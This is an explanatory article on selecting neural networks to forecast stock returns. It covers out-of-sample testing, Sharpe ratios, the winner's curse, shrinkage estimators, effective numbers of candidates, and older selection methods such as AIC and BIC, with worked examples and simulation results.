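# Choosing a neural network to forecast stock returns, and the selection bias this creates

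## Forecasting stock returns with a neural network

Forecasting a stock return means using information available today to estimate how much a share or a whole market will gain or lose over a coming period, usually a day, a month or a year. Researchers and investors have tried using neural networks for this since the late 1980s. A neural network is a flexible statistical formula whose numbers a computer adjusts until the outputs fit past data. Nobody knows beforehand which network will suit the task, so forecasters train many, compare them on past data and keep the one that looks best. Because stock returns are mostly noise, that network beats the others partly by luck, so its record overstates how well it will do later. This overstatement is called selection bias, and its size depends a good deal on how the forecaster ran the search.

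### Returns, and two ways to forecast them

A return is the change in an asset's price over a period plus any dividend, all divided by the starting price. A share that rises from $100 to $103 and pays a $1 dividend has returned 4%. The excess return is the return minus the interest an investor could have earned without risk, usually measured by the rate on US Treasury bills. If bills paid 0.3% over the same period, the excess return was 3.7%.

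Forecasting the price itself, rather than the return, makes almost any method look accurate. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, from late 2021 to mid-2025. Using each day's close as the forecast for the next day gave a correlation of 0.997 with the actual closes and a typical error of 53 index points. None of their five linear regressions got the error below 54. A chart of such forecasts closely follows the actual prices but doesn't help an investor decide whether to buy.

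Research on returns covers two forecasting tasks. The first is to forecast the whole market's return each month, which an investor can use to decide how much to hold in shares and how much in cash. The second is to forecast the returns of many individual stocks each month and rank them against each other, which researchers call forecasting the cross-section of returns. The usual way to trade on a ranking is a long-short portfolio, which buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest (selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes a profit if their price falls). A forecast that is three percentage points too high for every stock would badly mislead an investor choosing between shares and cash, but it would not change the ranking.

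The two tasks also differ in how much data is available. *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey by Kelly and Xiu (2023), puts the market's history at several hundred monthly returns, so few that after a handful of research attempts nobody can plausibly call any part of it unseen. Ranking stocks provides a few thousand times as many observations, and most of the recent work with neural networks is on this task.

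### A network with 31 parameters

The network most used for this purpose is the feed-forward network, in which numbers pass from inputs to output in one direction. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, explain it with a very small example that has four inputs and five hidden units. For a stock, the inputs *z* might be its return over the past year, its size, its volatility and the ratio of its accounting value to its market value. Each hidden unit multiplies the four inputs by weights of its own, adds a constant, and applies a simple rule called ReLU: keep the result if it is positive, otherwise replace it with zero. The output then combines the five results *h* in the same weighted way, without the rule:

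$$h_k = \max\Big(0,\; a_k + \sum_{j=1}^{4} b_{kj} z_j\Big), \qquad \text{forecast} = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} c_k h_k$$

Each of the five hidden units has four weights and a constant, which makes 25 parameters. The output has another six, so the network has 31 in total. Without the hidden units, it would be an ordinary linear regression with five parameters.

Hidden units can make the effect of one input depend on another. Suppose each input is a rank between −1 and 1, and one unit has a weight of 0.5 on past return, −0.5 on size, zero on the other two, and a constant of −0.3. A smallish stock (size −0.4) with a strong past year (0.6) gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the unit passes on 0.2. A largish stock (size 0.4) with the same past year gives 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the unit passes on zero, as it would for that stock whatever its past return. The unit therefore makes past returns count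 for small companies but not for large ones, which a linear regression cannot do unless someone adds that combination of inputs by hand.

Real networks are larger. Gu and colleagues used 920 inputs, and the smallest network they compared had one layer of 32 hidden units, or about 29,500 parameters by the same count. Others had up to five layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its inputs. A network's architecture is the number of layers and units it has and the way they connect.

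Training sets the parameters. The computer starts from random values, takes a random batch of past observations, and measures the squared differences between the network's forecasts and the returns that followed. It then works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats with another batch. Forecasters often add a penalty on large weights so that the network is less likely to fit quirks of the training data.

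The forecaster has to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the size of each step (the learning rate) and the strength of the penalty. A number called the seed determines the random starting values and the order of the batches. The same architecture trained on the same data with a different seed can give different forecasts.

### Fitting, choosing and testing

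A large enough network can reproduce its training data exactly, noise included, so a close fit to those data is little evidence that it forecasts well. Forecasters usually deal with this by dividing the historical data into three periods. Gu and colleagues began with a training period from 1957 to 1974, on which they fitted the networks, and a validation period from 1975 to 1986, on which they compared hyperparameter settings. They kept 1987 to 2016 as the test period, refitting the networks once a year as they moved through it. The validation results overstate how well the chosen settings forecast, because the settings were chosen for doing well in that period. Forecasters therefore need a test period that they used for neither fitting nor choosing, and results from it are called "out-of-sample".

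A forecast also needs something to beat. This benchmark can be a forecast of zero, the average past return, or for a strategy simply holding the market. The usual score for forecasts is the out-of-sample R², the share by which the network's squared errors fall below those of the benchmark. Against a forecast of zero, with *r* the actual excess return and *r̂* the forecast, it is

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r - \hat r)^2}{\sum r^2}$$

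where the sums run over every stock and month in the test period. Suppose two stocks return +10% and −8%, and the forecasts were +1% and −1%. The squared errors add up to 81 + 49 = 130, the squared returns to 100 + 64 = 164, and R² is about 21%. Forecasts worse than zero give a negative R². The benchmark belongs next to the number whenever anyone reports it: Lai (2025), in *Multilayer Perceptron Neural Network Models in Asset Pricing*, had to correct earlier results because a ready-made software function computed the denominator in the wrong way and understated R².

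Investors care more about what a forecast would have earned. A backtest simulates this by applying a trading strategy's rules to past data, month by month, as though the investor had been trading then. The most common summary of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It is roughly the reward per unit of risk. For comparison, Edén Wallberg and Karolin (2026) report in *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* that a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 10% a year on average between 2005 and 2025, with a standard deviation of 19% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.45.

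A statistical test can help judge whether a result like that is due to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, here usually that the network forecasts no better than the benchmark or that the strategy's true excess return is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For example, if a strategy's true Sharpe ratio were zero, and its returns were independent over time and roughly bell-shaped, it would still show a ratio of 0.45 or better over ten years about 8% of the time, and over twenty years about 2% of the time. Both probabilities apply only to a single strategy that the investor chose before looking at the data.

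### How weak the signal is

The neural networks of Gu and colleagues had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.33% to 0.40% on individual stocks, among the best results in their comparison. An R² of 0.4% leaves 99.6% of squared returns unexplained.

In *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020) describe a typical stock with an expected return of about 5% a year above cash and a volatility of nearly 40% a year, or about 11.5% a month. For such a stock, an R² of 0.4% cuts the typical monthly forecast error from 11.55% to 11.52%. That can still be profitable, because an investor who holds hundreds of stocks averages away much of the noise in each. But an improvement this small is hard to detect, and the difference between two decent networks is even smaller.

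Competition keeps the predictable part of returns small. According to Israel and colleagues, traders who can predict a price rise buy until the price has risen, which removes the predictability. After that, prices move mainly on unforeseen news. The same process makes patterns fade once enough people trade on them. Image recognition does not have this problem, since "cats do not begin morphing into dogs", they write, once a program gets good at spotting cats.

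Forecasting over a longer horizon strengthens the signal but leaves fewer observations. Israel and colleagues regressed the US market's return on a long-run price-earnings ratio, using data from 1926 to 2018. The R² was 0.5% at a one-month horizon, with 1,115 observations, and 29.6% at a five-year horizon, with 19. Both R² values were calculated on the data used to fit the regression, so they overstate how well it would forecast new returns.

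Large neural networks first became well known for image recognition. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, had about 61 million parameters. It worked because it had a huge number of training pictures and because people can say with near certainty which ones contain a cat. If two image networks score about the same, researchers can collect more pictures and compare the networks again. Researchers comparing two return forecasters have only one market history, so they must wait for new months of data and cannot rerun the 1990s to see whether the same forecaster would win again.

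Having thousands of stocks only partly makes up for the short history, because stocks move together. The sample of Gu and colleagues has around 6,200 stocks in an average month over 60 years, or more than four million monthly returns, but these are worth far fewer independent observations. Israel and colleagues report an average correlation of 71% between pairs of portfolios in a standard set of 100. That figure probably overstates the problem for single stocks, because combining stocks into portfolios removes much of the variation particular to each company, and Kelly and Xiu stress that this accounts for most of the variation in single stocks. The useful amount of data is somewhere between 720 months and four million returns, but nobody can say exactly where.

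The length of the validation period often matters most when choosing a network. Gu and colleagues used twelve years, over which the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.3, again assuming that returns are independent over time. This is two-thirds of the S&P 500 fund's Sharpe ratio. Two networks fitted to the same data will tend to make similar trades, so the gap between them is less uncertain, but a forecaster still has to detect true differences that are small compared with those due to chance.

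### How the candidates multiply

A forecaster has to decide which stocks to include, which inputs to use, what to predict, how far back the training data should go, how many layers and units the network should have, how strongly to penalise large weights, how fast to train and when to stop, and how to turn the forecasts into trades. Changing any one of these settings produces another candidate, so there are a great many networks to choose between. The table shows how many candidates result from only six of these decisions, with a few options for each.

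| Decision | Options in this example | Candidates so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | One, two, three, four or five | 5 |
| Penalty on large weights | Weak, medium or strong | 15 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 or 0.01 | 30 |
| Return to forecast | Above Treasury bills or above the market | 60 |
| Training data | All past years or recent years only | 120 |
| Seed | Ten different seeds | 1,200 |

Seeds belong in this list because they change results, even though no one has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), the seed decided which training examples each stock-ranking network received, and changing it moved the Sharpe ratio at least as much as changing the network's design did.

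Published searches grow in the same way. Sitaula and Opitz compared single-layer and multi-layer versions of two types of network that read days in order. They searched over training algorithms, learning rates and batch sizes, and trained each configuration 30 times because the random start changes the result. Part of the search happens before a forecaster begins, because the inputs come from decades of published studies. Gu and colleagues presume that researchers tried many more predictors, found that they failed and never reported them.

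The choices also affect the results. *Better by design* (2024), a summary by the asset manager Robeco of research by Minghui Chen, Matthias Hanauer and Tobias Kalsbach, describes 1,056 machine-learning models built from different combinations of seven design choices. Not all were neural networks, but all used the same set of signals for US stocks. In backtests from 1987 to 2021, the models' long-short portfolios earned between 0.13% and 1.98% a month before trading costs, with annual Sharpe ratios from 0.08 to 1.82.

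## Why the best-looking network tends to disappoint

The best of the 1,056 models in Robeco's summary probably came first partly because of a better design and partly because of luck, and only the design will help an investor in later years.

A score measured on past data can be written as the sum of two parts:

$$x_k = \theta_k + e_k$$

Here *x* is the measured score of network *k*, θ is its true skill, meaning its average score over many histories like the one observed, and the error *e* is luck. Luck averages zero for a network that the forecaster picked in advance, because it is as likely to help as to hurt. But it averages above zero for the network with the highest score, because good luck helps a network get the highest score.

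Choosing between just two networks is enough to produce the bias. Suppose both have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but by chance each has a measured ratio of either +0.3 or −0.3, independently and with equal probability. In three of the four possible outcomes, at least one network shows +0.3. A forecaster who always keeps the better one will see an average measured ratio of 0.15, although neither network has any skill. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, uses Jensen's inequality to show the general result that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

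Economists call this effect the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Each company had to estimate what the oil was worth, and the one that overestimated it most tended to win. When someone chooses among options by estimated value, the effect is usually called the optimizer's curse, which *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

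### The expected maximum of K scores

Suppose that *K* networks have no skill and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of one. The best score is below *x* only if all *K* scores are, which has probability Φ(*x*)ᴷ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below *x*. With φ for the height of the bell curve, the expected best score is

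$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this as one case of a formula that covers every rank. Computed numerically, the integral is 1.03 for four networks, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

A rough argument explains how fast it grows. The best of *K* scores should lie near the value that about one score in *K* exceeds. The chance of exceeding *x* falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/*K* gives

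$$x \approx \sqrt{2\ln K}$$

This is an upper limit, and it is loose for searches of ordinary size. For 100 networks it gives 3.03, while the true value is 2.51. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03.

The bias grows slowly as more networks are tried. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard errors of expected luck, going from ten to 100 adds another 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. So even a small search creates a good part of the bias, and trying another 100 networks after the first 900 adds very little to it.

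### One hundred networks without skill

To turn these numbers into Sharpe ratios, a forecaster needs the standard error of a measured Sharpe ratio. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give it for independent, normally distributed returns:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}}$$

where *SR* is the true annual Sharpe ratio, *y* the number of years and *q* the number of returns per year. If the true ratio is zero, this is simply 1/√*y*, or about 0.32 for ten years. Using daily instead of monthly returns makes no difference in that case and very little in others, because the precision comes from the number of years.

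If a forecaster compares 100 independent networks, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on ten years of monthly returns, the best one can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 by luck alone. That is well above the S&P 500 fund's 0.45. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry the expected maximum is half of that, 2.508, and multiplying it by the standard error of 0.316 gives 0.79. Anyone who tested the best network as if it had been the only candidate would get a p-value of about 0.006, even though its expected Sharpe ratio in later years is zero.

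Shorter histories make this worse. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, the best of 45 independent strategies without skill has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.

### When some networks are better than others

Real candidates presumably differ in skill. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of the 100 networks are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured ratios then have a variance of 0.14 (0.04 from skill plus 0.10 from luck) and a standard deviation of 0.374. The winner's expected measured ratio is 2.508 × 0.374 = 0.94.

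How much of this is skill? Write *m* for the average true skill, τ for its standard deviation and σ for the standard error of the scores. Then

$$E[\theta \mid x] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

Skill accounts for 0.04/0.14, or 29%, of the variance in scores, so on average it also accounts for 29% of a network's distance from the mean. The winner's expected true Sharpe ratio is 0.286 × 0.94 = 0.27, and the selection bias is the remaining 0.67. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, since it pulls each score towards the mean.

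The formula does not include the number of candidates. If *m*, τ and σ are right, a network with a measured ratio of 0.94 has an expected true ratio of 0.27, whether it came first out of 100 or was the only one the forecaster looked at. A larger search matters because it produces a higher winning score, most of which shrinkage then removes. If all the networks have the same standard error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice, although its record greatly overstates how well it can be expected to perform.

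The best true Sharpe ratio among the 100 networks would be about 2.508 × 0.2 = 0.50, so a forecaster who chooses by noisy scores gets a little over half of what perfect knowledge would allow. *Valuing Winners* separates two definitions of the winner's curse, which are easy to confuse here. The winning score is 0.44 higher than the true Sharpe ratio of the best network available, and 0.67 higher than that of the network the forecaster actually chose. The second figure is the one that matters to someone about to invest in the chosen network.

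In practice nobody knows τ, but the spread of the scores gives a clue. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, recommends the James-Stein estimator, which shrinks the winner's score towards the average of all candidates by the factor

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{(K-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\right)$$

In the example, the sum would be about 99 × 0.14 = 13.9, which gives a factor of 0.29, almost exactly right. But the variance of 100 scores could easily come out at 0.12 or 0.16 instead of 0.14, which would make the factor 0.18 or 0.38. The calculation also requires the scores of the losing networks, so a forecaster who has deleted failed trials can't do it.

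Pav tested several estimators on 60,000 simulated searches, each among 10 to about 2,500 strategies with independent returns. The rank correlation between the winner's measured Sharpe ratio and its true one was only 0.21, but James-Stein shrinkage raised it to 0.76. Much of that improvement came from distinguishing searches whose strategies differed a lot in skill from those whose strategies hardly differed, so it would be smaller when comparing searches of the same kind.

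Nobody can check the shrinkage formula directly on stock returns, because the true Sharpe ratios are unknown. Hu and Tang checked it on language models, where more data were easy to get. They had the models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and scored each version on a small set of questions and on several hundred others. When the small set had 16 questions, the winner's lead on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the small set, depending on the task and model. Shrinking the winners' leads by a factor estimated from the scores brought their average to within 0.6 percentage points of the lead on the other questions, compared with 5.0 points before. The formula shrank the leads somewhat too little where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, because such outliers widen the spread of skill without making the good candidates easier to tell apart. Networks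 whose training fails could have the same effect.

### Simulated searches

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, ran the kind of search described above on artificial returns. The returns were random noise with an average of zero over 2,520 trading days, about ten years, so no strategy could forecast them. Each simulation compared the t-statistics (average return divided by its standard error) of *K* independent strategies on one part of the data, then retested the strategy with the most extreme t-statistic on a later part. Nikolopoulos ran 1,000 simulations for each value of *K*.

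| Candidates | Winner's average statistic, selection data | Same strategy, later data | Winners beyond 1.96 in selection data | Expected maximum if only gains count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% | 3.24 |

A single strategy without skill lands above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time, so researchers often use 1.96 as a threshold. With 100 candidates, nearly every winner passed it.

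The search ignored the sign of the results, so a strategy that lost heavily could also win. This is nearly the same as adding the reverse of every strategy and searching among twice as many candidates. The winning statistics are therefore higher than those in the last column, which apply to a forecaster who keeps the network with the highest Sharpe ratio. On later data the winners did no better than a strategy picked at random. Their later results average 0.8 instead of zero because the sign is ignored, and 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal draw.

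The later results stay flat because none of the candidates had any skill. In *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, Xue (2026) searched among real networks that had some, using artificial series and German electricity prices instead of stock returns. Xue trained 96 configurations on each dataset, ranked them on a validation period and then tested them on data in which the relationships between the inputs had changed. On the artificial data, widening the search from one configuration to all 96 cut the winner's validation error from 0.068 to 0.0375. The winner's error on the changed data fell from 0.760 to 0.606 with 16 configurations, but rose to 0.633 with 96. The kind of luck described by the formulas above cannot explain that rise, because under their assumptions a wider search never lowers the winner's expected skill. Xue's explanation is that some networks also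 did well in validation by relying on relationships that later broke down, and a wider search found more of these networks. Stock markets change too, so the shrinkage formula may overestimate a winner's skill there.

### Candidates that resemble each other

The networks in a real search are not independent: because they make similar trades, they tend to be lucky in the same years. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce as much selection bias as the actual, correlated ones. Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations ρ between the candidates' scores:

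$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

If all candidates are independent, each correlates only with itself, so the sum and the effective number are both *K*. If all are identical, the sum is *K*² and the effective number is one.

Nikolopoulos tested the formula on 500 strategies without skill, arranged in groups. The predictions come from applying the theory of maxima to the effective number, again ignoring signs.

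| Arrangement of the 500 candidates | Effective number by the formula | Predicted winning statistic | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All practically identical | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 groups, practically identical within each | 10.1 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| 100 groups, practically identical within each | 106.7 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| All independent | 500 | 3.27 | 3.26 |
| 10 groups, correlation 0.8 within each | 15.4 | 2.12 | 2.81 |
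| One group, correlation 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.34 | 2.56 |

The formula works very well when the candidates in a group are near copies of each other, but it predicts too little bias when they are merely similar. In the last row, it gives an effective number of about three, but in the simulations of independent strategies, about 50 candidates were needed to produce a winning statistic that high. Nikolopoulos describes this as a failure at the extreme, where a single noisy group makes up the whole search. The row with ten groups suggests that the problem is wider, since the winners there beat the prediction by a third. The paper's mathematical appendix is worded more carefully, and links the formula to the maximum only for independent groups of highly correlated candidates.

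If every pair of networks has the same correlation ρ, part of each network's luck is common to all of them and can't help any one of them win. The rest has a standard deviation of √(1−ρ) times the original, so the winner's expected luck shrinks by the same factor. For the 100 networks without skill, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the expected best Sharpe ratio from 0.79 to 0.25. The expected best of three independent networks is about 0.27, so the effective number of independent networks is just under three, whereas Nikolopoulos's formula gives 1.2.

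The effective number also depends on which correlations a forecaster measures. In another of Nikolopoulos's simulations, 1,000 sets of forecasts had correlations of 0.9 with each other and an effective number of 1.24. When the strategies traded only on their most extreme forecasts, they traded on different days, the effective number rose to 3.34, and the average winning statistic rose from 1.82 to 2.63. For networks that feed a trading rule, the strategies' returns are therefore a better basis for estimating the effective number than the forecasts.

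One of these experiments tuned boosted decision trees, another flexible forecasting method, on random noise. It is the closest of them to a search among networks. Its 400 settings had an effective number of only 2.9, yet the winning statistic averaged 2.56, and 88% of winners passed the 1.96 threshold. A single setting averaged 0.83, no more than chance would produce, so the higher winning statistics came from choosing among settings. A low effective number from this formula is therefore weak evidence that a search was harmless.

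### Other reasons why a record can be too good

A single network can overfit even if no others were tried. One with 29,500 parameters could fit 120 monthly market returns exactly and still have no ability to forecast. A validation period exposes this. Selection bias arises in the validation scores themselves, even when nothing has been fitted, as with random trading strategies.

**Leakage** occurs when a model gets information it could not have had on the date of the forecast. Unlike selection bias, it can inflate results in later data as much as in the selection data. Nikolopoulos simulated a strategy that could see the next day's return, and it passed the 1.96 threshold in every simulation, both in the selection data and afterwards. The best of 100 random strategies passed it in 99% of simulations in the selection data, but in only 5.5% afterwards. A good result on later historical data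 therefore gives some protection against selection bias but none against leakage.

**Survivorship bias** comes from the choice of stocks. A forecaster who tests a network on data since 2005, using today's members of the S&P 500, leaves out Lehman Brothers, the bank that went bankrupt in 2008. Losses like that are missing from every candidate's backtest, so even the average candidate looks too good.

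**Publication bias** is selection among studies. If 20 teams each test one worthless network at the 5% level, on average one will find a significant result by chance, and it may be the only team to publish. Journal readers then see the same result as if a single team had tried all 20 networks and reported only the best. Bailey and colleagues make a similar complaint about the hundreds of papers that each claim to have found a factor explaining stock returns.

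### When the bias does little harm

The table varies one assumption at a time in the example with 100 networks. The last column is the difference between the winner's expected measured ratio and its expected true ratio.

| Version of the example | Winner's measured Sharpe ratio | Its true Sharpe ratio | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 networks, ten years, true ratios with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
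| Four networks | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Forty years of data | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| True ratios with standard deviation 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between the networks' returns | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

In this example, a longer history makes the record less inflated and the choice better. Hu and Tang's experiments with language models clearly confirm only the first benefit. The final score of a search was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With more test questions, the true improvement grew on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics problems.

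Large differences in skill also reduce the problem, because the best candidate then wins even when it is unlucky. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three options whose estimates have a standard error of one. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. This bias falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 if they are three standard errors apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes how, as data accumulate, the bias builds up while several models are competing for the lead and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead. For stock returns that may take decades. Two independent strategies with true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 and 0.5 are one standard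 error apart, in Smith and Winkler's sense, only after 25 years.

The bias in the table is smallest when correlation is high, and Pav found the same pattern in simulations. When the strategies' returns were almost perfectly correlated, the winner's measured Sharpe ratio needed no correction, and shrinking it made the estimate worse. But networks that trade so alike will usually be closer in skill than the example assumes, so there is less to gain from choosing among them. They can also all have been lucky together, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

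Cutting the number of candidates makes the winner's record less inflated, but if the forecaster drops networks at random, it also lowers the winner's true Sharpe ratio, from 0.27 with 100 networks to 0.11 with four. A shorter list helps only if the forecaster has good reasons, from outside the validation data, for leaving out particular networks.

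## Deciding which networks to compare

In 1988 the econometrician Halbert White fitted the earliest well-known neural network for stock returns. It had five hidden units, and he fitted it to 1,000 daily returns on IBM shares, using the previous five returns as inputs. It fitted those days far better than a linear regression on the same inputs, but its forecasts for the 500 days before and the 500 days after had almost no correlation with the actual returns. White had not picked the network from a long list of candidates, so the poor forecasts came mainly from overfitting. Its 36 parameters had been fitted to noise or to patterns that did not last. The obvious remedy was a smaller network, and during the 1990s forecasters tried several ways to choose its size.

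### Charging for each parameter

Judged by fit to the training data alone, the largest network on the list will nearly always win. An information criterion corrects for this by adding a charge for size. The two best-known ones, for errors that follow a normal distribution, are

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{SSE}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{SSE}{n} + k\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of observations, *k* the number of parameters and *SSE* the sum of squared errors on the training data. The forecaster keeps the network with the lowest value. Hirotugu Akaike proposed AIC in 1973 and Gideon Schwarz proposed BIC in 1978, so some papers call BIC the Schwarz criterion.

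Suppose a forecaster has 1,000 daily returns and compares a linear regression on five inputs, which has six parameters, with a 36-parameter network like White's. The network's squared errors are 15% lower, which reduces the first term by 1,000 × ln(1/0.85) = 162.5. Its 30 extra parameters add 60 to AIC and 30 × 6.91 = 207.2 to BIC, so the network has the lower AIC but the regression has the lower BIC. The network would need to cut squared errors by more than 5.8% to have the lower AIC and by more than 18.7% to have the lower BIC.

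Both criteria take little computation and need no validation period, which helps when data are scarce. La Rocca and Perna (2015), in *Model Selection for Neural Network Models*, note that researchers who work with networks usually prefer BIC because it picks smaller ones, but that the criteria can still favour networks with too many parameters. In 2001, Min Qi and Guoqiang Peter Zhang tested AIC, BIC and several variants on networks forecasting the S&P 500, an exchange rate and an interest rate. None of the criteria reliably predicted how well a network would forecast later data.

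One likely reason is that a parameter in a network can overfit more than a parameter in a regression. Adding a useless input to a regression lowers the first term of AIC by about one on average, so a penalty of two is usually enough to keep the input out. A hidden unit can place its bend anywhere in the range of the inputs, and training searches for the position that best fits the noise. Its parameters can therefore lower the first term by an average of more than one each.

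For large modern networks, by contrast, AIC and BIC penalize parameters too heavily. The smallest network of Gu and colleagues has 29,505 parameters. Even with four million monthly returns, it would score better than a forecast of zero on AIC only if it cut squared errors in training by more than about 1.5%, and on BIC only if it cut them by more than 10.6%. But the forecaster restricts such a network with penalties on its weights and by stopping its training early, so it is less flexible than its parameter count implies.

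Even when the parameters are counted correctly, a selection criterion can choose a model that forecasts badly. *Implementing statistical criteria to select return forecasting models* (Bossaerts and Hillion, 1999) used several criteria to choose models for international stock markets. The models were linear, so they had none of the problems that hidden units create. They fitted past returns, but even the best could not forecast returns outside the data used to fit them, and Bossaerts and Hillion ruled out low statistical power as the explanation. At best, a criterion calculated on the training data estimates how a model would perform on more data of the same kind, and that estimate may be of little use if the market changes.

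### Adding and removing parts

Pruning starts with a network that is deliberately too large. The forecaster trains it, removes the weights that contribute least to the fit, retrains the remaining network and repeats until the errors start to rise. La Rocca and Perna think judging weights individually can mislead, because very different networks can fit the same data equally well. For example, swapping two hidden units changes every weight attached to them but leaves the forecast the same.

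A forecaster can also start with a small network and test whether one more hidden unit would explain some of the remaining errors. If the extra unit is useless, its input weights have no effect on the forecast, so the data cannot determine them and the usual significance thresholds do not apply. Tae-Hwy Lee, White and Clive Granger avoided this problem in 1993 by giving the extra units random input weights and then testing whether their outputs were related to the errors. Each test can still give a false positive, so a forecaster who keeps testing new units will eventually add a useless one.

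La Rocca and Perna allow for repeated testing when they choose inputs. For each input *j* they calculate how steeply the network's forecast *f* responds to it, squared and averaged over the data:

$$\theta_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

An input's value on this measure is zero only if the input never matters. The procedure recalculates the values on many random subsets of the data to estimate how large the largest would be by chance. Inputs whose values exceed this threshold stay in the network. The procedure then sets a new threshold for the remaining inputs and repeats until no more pass. In large samples, this keeps the probability of accepting even one useless input below a chosen level, such as 5%. But the proof assumes that observations are independent, which monthly returns on thousands of stocks are not, and that hidden units respond smoothly,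 which ReLU units do not.

### Judging networks by their forecasts

A more direct approach is to test each candidate on data it has not seen. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, did this for nine US economic series, including unemployment, interest rates and corporate profits. They compared 21 linear models with two models that they rebuilt every quarter: a network with up to five hidden units and a linear model whose inputs could change. They refitted the models on moving windows of roughly 10 to 19 years and scored the forecasts over 45 quarters. To keep later revisions from leaking into the forecasts, they collected the first published value of each figure from old issues of a government journal.

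The rebuilt models often beat the fixed ones, and sometimes the professional forecasters too. BIC, calculated on the fitting data, was not a reliable guide to which model would forecast best. (Swanson and White had nevertheless used BIC to set the size of their network each quarter, so their results show that a network chosen this way can be useful, though not that BIC chose the best one.)

Swanson and White argue that comparing forecasts does not require any of the models to be correct, and that a well-designed comparison will almost certainly find the best model given enough data. But 45 quarters is not much data. If 23 models were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. The models used overlapping data and inputs, so the true figure must be lower. Swanson and White acknowledge that it can be hard to say how often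 two equally good models would appear to differ.

### Five architectures fixed in advance

Gu and colleagues, whose approach many later studies copied, fixed five architectures in advance because they considered it unrealistic and unnecessary to search through countless ones. They kept the number small because return data are scarce compared with the data in most applications of neural networks. The first architecture has one hidden layer of 32 units, and each of the others adds a layer half as wide as the one before, following a rule of thumb from a 1993 textbook.

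Most of the 920 inputs come from 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and past returns. Every month, the study ranked the stocks on each characteristic and scaled the ranks from −1 to 1. Each scaled rank is an input on its own and again when multiplied by each of eight economy-wide variables, such as the Treasury bill rate. The other 74 inputs indicate a company's industry. To avoid leakage, the study assumed investors see quarterly accounting figures at least four months late and annual ones at least six months late. Many studies drop penny stocks and financial companies, but this one kept them, partly because each such filter is another choice that can lead to data snooping.

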